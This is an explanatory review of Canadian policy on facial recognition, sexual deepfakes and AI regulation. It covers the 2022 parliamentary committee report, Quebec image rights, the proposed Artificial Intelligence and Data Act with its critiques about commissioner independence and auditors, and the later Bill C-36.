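The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics heard 33 witnesses and received eight briefs before reporting in October 2022. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*, makes 19 recommendations, which overlap considerably with the brief but do not match it exactly.

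| | Brief, June 2022 | Committee, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pause | Federal institutions, at the very least | Federal police and Canadian industry |
| Exceptions to the pause | None | Consultation with the Privacy Commissioner, or a judge's authorisation |
| Lasting limits | No identification without notice and either consent or explicit legislation | A law that defines acceptable uses and prohibits others, including mass surveillance |
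| Private companies | Special protection for biometric information in PIPEDA | Opt-in consent, and no refusing service to people who decline |
| Copied photographs | No specific rule | A ban on taking images from the internet or public spaces to fill databases |

The committee's exception for a judge's authorisation is an improvement because it would let police search for a murderer or an abused child during the pause if they could justify the search to a judge. That addresses much of the security argument against the pause. The other exception is far too loose, since its wording would let a police force consult the Privacy Commissioner, ignore the advice and proceed.

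The committee also wanted section 4 of the Privacy Act to require that an institution's suppliers act lawfully, which would have settled the RCMP dispute. It wanted government bodies to disclose free trials as well. That proposal is very close to what Stevens and Brandusescu had written, and Brandusescu testified before the committee about procurement, so it is plausible that they influenced it. Their influence on the moratorium is harder to claim because most witnesses supported it.

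Members of all four parties on the committee backed the recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian lawmakers recommend moratorium, regulations for facial recognition use*. Advocates were unhappy with the government's reply, as the title of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund's *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government’s response to the ETHI Report* shows. A year later, civil liberties groups were making much the same complaint about Bill C-27, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed privacy, AI legislation doesn’t limit business use of facial recognition* (2023). Stevens and five co-authors had wanted the bill to prohibit some biometric uses outright.

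### Image rights in Quebec and the other provinces

Rules on collecting information don't help much against deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures or recordings of a real person doing or saying something they didn't, because the maker may need only one photograph that the victim posted herself. LEAF (2026) describes "nudifying" apps, many of which work only on women and girls, that turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Students have used them on classmates in Winnipeg, Calgary and Guelph.

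Stevens came to the subject through *Doe 464533 v ND*, a case about a real video. A young Ontario woman sent an intimate recording to a former boyfriend who had pressed her for it, and he put it on a pornography website. He did not defend the lawsuit. In January 2016 a judge awarded her $100,000 in damages, partly for public disclosure of private facts, a legal ground that was new to Canada. It applies when someone publicises another person's private life in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive and that is of no legitimate public concern.

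Stevens published a comment on the case in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology* in 2017. The case was already a weak precedent by then, because another judge had set the award aside so that the man could defend himself. An Ontario court accepted the same legal ground for a claim in a similar case in 2018.

A deepfake doesn't fit that ground well, since a fabricated video discloses no private fact. Victims in common-law provinces need another legal claim. Defamation may work if viewers believe the fake. In 2019, an Ontario judge recognised a claim for putting someone in a false light, which is a closer fit. Some provinces have also passed statutes on intimate images, and British Columbia's covers altered ones. A victim's options therefore depend a lot on where she lives and what kind of fake it is.

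Quebec's approach is based on a person's right to their own image. Article 36 of its Civil Code lists, among possible invasions of privacy, using someone's "name, image, likeness or voice" for anything other than legitimately informing the public. The wording does not require the picture to be intimate, offensive or real.

In the leading case, an arts magazine published a photograph of Pascale Aubry, then 17, sitting on a step in Montréal, without her consent. The photograph showed nothing shameful, but in 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld her award of $2,000. It held that the right to one's image is part of the right to privacy under Quebec's Charter of human rights and freedoms. The court weighed that right against free expression and found no public interest strong enough to outweigh it.

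*Dignity, Gendered Harm, and A Flexible Approach*, Stevens's 2022 article on this right, aptly calls the approach flexible, since the same rule can cover both a street photograph and a sexual deepfake. A Quebec court can order the person responsible to stop and to pay damages. But the claimant must still prove fault and harm, and she must find whoever made or posted the image. The right's breadth does little to help her if the image came from an anonymous account on a foreign website.

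### The 2025 deepfake article and the federal bill

By 2019, Stevens had warned Canadians about deepfakes in a short piece for the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice. In December 2025, Stevens published the opinion piece "Canada Must Do More to Protect Women and Girls from Harmful Deepfakes" with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario.

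At about the same time, in late 2025, the federal government introduced a bill to make sexual deepfakes a crime. The Criminal Code already prohibited sharing intimate images without consent, but it defined such an image as a recording of a person who had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time, and a deepfake has no such moment of recording. According to McGill University's *Rise of AI deepfakes fuels urgent call for stronger protections* (2026), recent court rulings had exposed gaps that let perpetrators avoid conviction. The bill was still a proposal when McGill published that article on May 28, 2026, and Parliament may have passed it later that year.

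A criminal offence would give police a reason to act and might deter some people, perhaps including teenagers who now treat the apps as a joke, but it would not take a picture down. Michelle Abel of the National Council of Women of Canada made this objection in Unpublished's *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (2026). She preferred the American Take It Down Act, which requires social media companies to remove reported sexual images within 48 hours. Quick removal would probably help most victims more than a prosecution a year later. A short deadline may lead platforms to delete lawful material to be safe, so there needs to be some way to appeal.

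The Online Harms Act, which the government introduced in 2024, would have gone further by setting a 24-hour deadline for removing intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, and creating a commission to enforce it. It did not pass before the 2025 election. Around the start of 2026, users of X used its chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and in some cases of children. In Lethbridge News Now's *Sexual deepfakes on X show need for online regulator, advocates say* (2026), Rosel Kim of LEAF called for a regulator with real powers and said that the only effective defence currently seemed to be making one's account private. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, said victims could get little direct help. Stevens and co-authors had interviewed both Kim and Dunn for the Parliament Hill study.

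Canada may be getting a regulator. The Dais has published an undated piece titled "The Digital Safety Act Is Here. Canada Must Get This Done", which suggests that Parliament had not yet passed the bill.

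## Enforceable rules for AI: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and later papers

AIDA would have been Canada's first federal law on how companies build and use AI. Its main duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which the bill left for later regulations to define. Companies would have had to check these systems for risks of harm or bias, reduce those risks, keep records, publish a description of each system, and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm.

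The bill also created three crimes. The first was knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build or run an AI system. The second was releasing a system that caused serious harm, if the person knew such harm was likely or was reckless about the risk. The third was releasing a system to defraud the public, if someone lost a substantial amount of money as a result.

In a 2022 report, Tessono, Stevens and their colleagues argued that the government had not consulted the public on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. They also argued that the bill's commissioner would depend on a minister, that government bodies were exempt, that the bill defined AI in two conflicting ways, and that it did too little to protect human rights.

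The Government of Canada replied to its critics twice in 2023. In March it published an explanatory paper, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. In November the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a House of Commons committee amendments drafted by his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). Many groups had made similar complaints by then, so the government's concessions cannot be attributed to any single report.

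### Consultation after the vote

AIDA surprised people who worked on AI policy. The 2021 federal budget had mentioned a new data commissioner, but nobody had announced an AI act. The government had consulted its own AI advisory council but published no record of the council's advice. Tessono and colleagues pointed out that the department behind the bill had recently held public consultations on quantum technology and bankruptcy rules. They asked the government to formally consult researchers, lawyers and the groups most exposed to biased systems, and to publish its analysis of how the bill would affect those groups.

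The government promised to consult on the regulations, but only after Parliament had passed the bill. Its timetable allowed six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and three more months before the rules took effect. This would have been too late for complaints about who enforces the law and who is exempt from it, because the act itself settled both, though it was a reasonable way to write regulations. In September 2023, 45 organisations and experts signed an open letter asking the minister to separate AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27 so that it could get more attention.

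### A commissioner inside the minister's department

AIDA gave responsibility for enforcement to the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, whose department also funds and promotes AI companies. The minister would choose a senior public servant as AI and Data Commissioner, who would have only the powers the minister delegated. Tessono and colleagues doubted that such a commissioner would be very critical. They preferred the model of the Commissioner of Competition, who runs an independent agency and does not report directly to the minister. The bill also allowed for an advisory committee, but gave it no budget, investigators or enforcement powers.

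They suggested three bodies that could do the job instead:

- The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, with new powers to inspect companies on its own initiative, much as Canada's food agency investigates a salmonella outbreak and coordinates recalls
- A new tribunal for AIDA, which would set standards for audits and take unlawful products off the market
- The privacy tribunal that Bill C-27 already proposed, with AIDA added to its work

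The Privacy Commissioner looks like the best of these options. A tribunal normally decides cases that someone else has investigated. If it inspected a company, recalled its product and then heard the dispute, it would be judging its own work. The commissioner's main weakness is limited expertise outside privacy, since an AI system can hurt people without misusing personal information.

The Government of Canada argued that AI was changing quickly and that enforcement decisions would shape policy, so enforcement and policy should stay together under the minister in the early years. This argument has some merit, because an independent regulator could end up rigidly enforcing outdated rules. But the government's design would also let a minister who hopes to attract an AI company decide whether to investigate that company.

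The November 2023 amendments partly addressed this criticism. They would have given the commissioner direct powers to investigate, enter premises, copy data and test AI systems, and they required an annual report. But the commissioner would still not have been independent, because the post would have stayed inside the department and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix a problem.

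### Who chooses the auditor

Under the original bill, the minister could demand an audit if there were reasonable grounds to think a company had broken certain rules. The company could audit itself or hire an outside auditor at its own expense.

Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company that can choose its auditor can avoid the strict ones. Tessono and colleagues also noted that the bill would not stop a company from hiring a firm run by a relative of its boss.

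Their best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers left this arrangement in place for a randomly selected comparison group. For the other plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team check some of the readings. Auditors under the usual arrangement tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

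This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement was bad and that a better one was possible, but it says less about payment alone, because the experiment changed several things at once and the second team's checks may have mattered just as much. Bias is also harder to measure than pollution, since even an honest auditor of a hiring tool would have had to decide what counts as a fair result. In 2022, AI auditing had no professional code and no agreement on whether computer scientists, statisticians or actuaries should do it.

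Tessono and colleagues therefore wanted an independent body to write the standards and accredit auditors. The audited company would have no say over who did the audit, who paid for it or what it covered.

The government's explanatory paper mentioned "qualified independent auditors" but did not specify who would choose them. The amendments would have let the commissioner conduct audits directly, which would have avoided the conflict of interest in those cases. But they would also have required the company behind a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, to have a third party assess its compliance before release. Regulations would have set the assessor's qualifications, but unless they also covered selection and payment, the company would have chosen and paid its own assessor, as the Gujarat plants did.

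### The exemption for government bodies

AIDA did not apply to federal departments or to systems under the direction of the Department of National Defence and the intelligence agencies. Tessono and colleagues saw no legal or constitutional reason for these exclusions. They pointed to the RCMP's unlawful use of Clearview AI and to National Defence's use of two AI-driven hiring services, and asked Parliament to extend AIDA to all government institutions.

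Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada refused, saying that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms already holds government to stricter standards than companies, and that federal bodies must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government policy. It also argued that AIDA would indirectly cover many government systems, because companies that sell AI to police forces and courts would have to comply.

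That last argument is decent, since governments buy much of their AI, but it leaves out the systems they build themselves and, more importantly, how officials use the ones they buy. AIDA might have put duties on Clearview but would have put none on the RCMP. The directive is a weak substitute. According to the Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), it is not legally enforceable and does not cover internal matters such as hiring, where National Defence had used AI.

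In a slight departure from the 2022 report, the submission accepted that AIDA was a private-sector law and called for separate legislation on public bodies, partly because a commissioner inside one department would be badly placed to supervise all the others. Separate legislation seems like the better plan.

### Two definitions of AI in one bill

Bill C-27 regulated AI in two places, with a different term and a different definition in each.

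| | CPPA | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Automated decision system | Artificial intelligence system |
| What the system does | Assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers | Processes data related to human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions |
| Techniques named | Rules-based systems, regression analysis, predictive analytics, machine learning, deep learning, neural networks or another technique | Genetic algorithms, neural networks, machine learning or another technique |

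Suppose an insurer uses machine learning to decide whether to cover a house, based on flood maps, soil surveys and the age of the roof. The software replaces an underwriter's judgment, so the CPPA applies, and the homeowner could ask for an explanation if a refusal affected her significantly. But soil surveys are arguably not "data related to human activities". If a court agreed, the insurer would have no duty under AIDA to check the software for bias, even though it could well be biased, because where people live often correlates with their race.

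AIDA covers image generators because they generate content, but the CPPA's rules on automated decisions do not apply to them because they don't assist or replace anyone's judgment.

Tessono and colleagues worried that companies would exploit these gaps, for example by claiming that their technique was not on one of the lists. The worry about the lists is a bit overdone, since both end with a catch-all. They recommended a single definition for both acts, based on what a system produces rather than how it works.

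The government largely accepted this for AIDA. The amended definition covered any technological system that uses a model to make inferences and generate output, including predictions, recommendations or decisions. It listed no techniques and dropped the words about human activities, so it would have covered the insurer's software.

The mismatch would have remained, however. The department chose the word "inferences" to separate AI from ordinary computing. A landlord's program that rejects everyone who earns less than three times the rent applies a fixed rule and infers very little, so it would probably have fallen outside AIDA, whereas the CPPA explicitly named rules-based systems.

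### Human rights and uses to ban

Most of the duties in Bill C-27 involved keeping records, managing risks and informing people. For instance, someone refused a loan by an algorithm could get an explanation, but the bill gave them no right to appeal. Tessono and colleagues wanted people to have the right to appeal such decisions and to object to automated processing of personal information. They also wanted special protection for everyone under 18, especially against commercial use of their data.

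Some uses of AI, they argued, are too dangerous to allow even with safeguards. They would have banned:

- Identifying people automatically from their faces or other biometric data, especially in public, with at most a few narrow exceptions
- Exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability
- Social scoring by public authorities, where a person's score leads to unjustified bad treatment

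All three have counterparts in the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. A ban on social scoring by public authorities would have had little effect in AIDA unless Parliament had also ended the exemption for government.

The amendments did not ban any of these uses, but they listed seven classes of high-impact system: hiring, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation and ranking, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. The list fixed a serious flaw in the original bill, which let companies judge for themselves whether their systems were high-impact. Because the minister could order only high-impact systems off the market, companies had an incentive to decide that theirs were not.

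The disagreement over face recognition was about whether to ban or regulate it. Regulation would have kept useful applications legal, such as searching for a missing child. But its safeguards would have depended heavily on risk assessments by the companies selling the software.

Tessono and colleagues also asked the harder question of whether a system's output is biased if it accurately reflects an unequal society. The explanatory paper gave a partial answer. A lender could consider income because it is relevant to credit, even though it correlates with race and gender. The lender could not use proxies for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness, or use a system that made existing inequality worse. This distinction is sensible, but a lender would often struggle to tell whether a particular variable is allowed.

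### From the 2022 report to Bill C-36

CIPPIC cited the report in 2023 but did not adopt all of its criticisms. Tessono and colleagues had said that AIDA's definition of AI was not technologically neutral, but CIPPIC described it as neutral and was more concerned that the bill did not define "high-impact". Stevens designed the layout of CIPPIC's report.

The 2023 submission by the Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy relied more heavily on the report, quoting part of its list of bans and repeating its arguments about audits and the commissioner. It also drew on an October 2023 roundtable with more than 30 participants, where the commissioner's lack of independence was described as "the most glaring travesty" in the bill. Tessono, Solomun and Andrey took part, so this was mostly the same group continuing its work, though Stevens was not among the named participants. The submission's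 new proposals included a way for people to complain to the commissioner and protection for whistleblowers.

Stevens's opinion piece in *The Hill Times* appeared in May 2024. Its title presented a sound AI law as a condition for Canada to lead the world on human rights. By then the government had proposed its amendments, but Parliament had not passed the bill. It died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

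The privacy half of Bill C-27 came back on June 15, 2026, as Bill C-36. The new bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). It regulates automated decision-making but does not bring back AIDA (AI Governance Tracker, *Bill C-36 (Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act) introduced*). By October, AI regulation and privacy reform were both subjects of debate in Parliament, according to Geist (2026) in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*.

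Bill C-36 includes some of what the 2022 paper called for. It would treat children's data as sensitive, according to Stan's *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (2026), although Bill C-27 had already done that. Fines could reach $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, but they may not apply until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

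Bill C-36 looks worse than Bill C-27 on independence. Bill C-27 would have left private-sector privacy with the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament. Bill C-36 would move it to a new commission that also oversees online safety, a plan that has divided experts, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. The campaign group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting foreign investment in AI. Tessono and colleagues had made almost the same objection to AIDA. The two may be linked, since someone from OpenMedia attended the 2023 roundtable, but the group could easily have reached such an obvious objection on its own.

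### Two papers on enforcement from 2024

Stevens also wrote about enforcement in two academic papers. Stevens, in *Academic and Legal Writing*, lists both under 2024.

Stevens was the sole author of "Model Standards, Model Law? The Path Dependence of PIPEDA's Enforceability Issues", published in the *Canadian Privacy Law Review*. Path dependence means that early choices limit later ones. An important early choice for PIPEDA was to build it around the Canadian Standards Association's Model Code, which began as a voluntary standard for business. Parliament attached the code to the act and specified that "should" in it indicates a recommendation, not an obligation. PIPEDA also made the Privacy Commissioner an ombudsperson, who can investigate and recommend but cannot fine anyone. The federal commissioner could therefore find that Clearview AI had broken the law but not penalise it.

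The other paper, written with Ma'n Zawati, is about machine-learning software that helps clinicians make decisions. Its title calls for transparency, evaluation and a move from "ethics-washing" to "enforceable regulation". Ethics-washing means using ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. For example, a company could promise that its diagnostic software is fair without publishing how well it works for different groups of patients.

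AIDA would have covered some of this software. The health class in the 2023 amendments included systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but excluded those that legally count as medical devices, which Health Canada already assesses before they go on sale. When the bill died, Health Canada still regulated the medical devices, but the duties the minister had proposed for the other systems never took effect.
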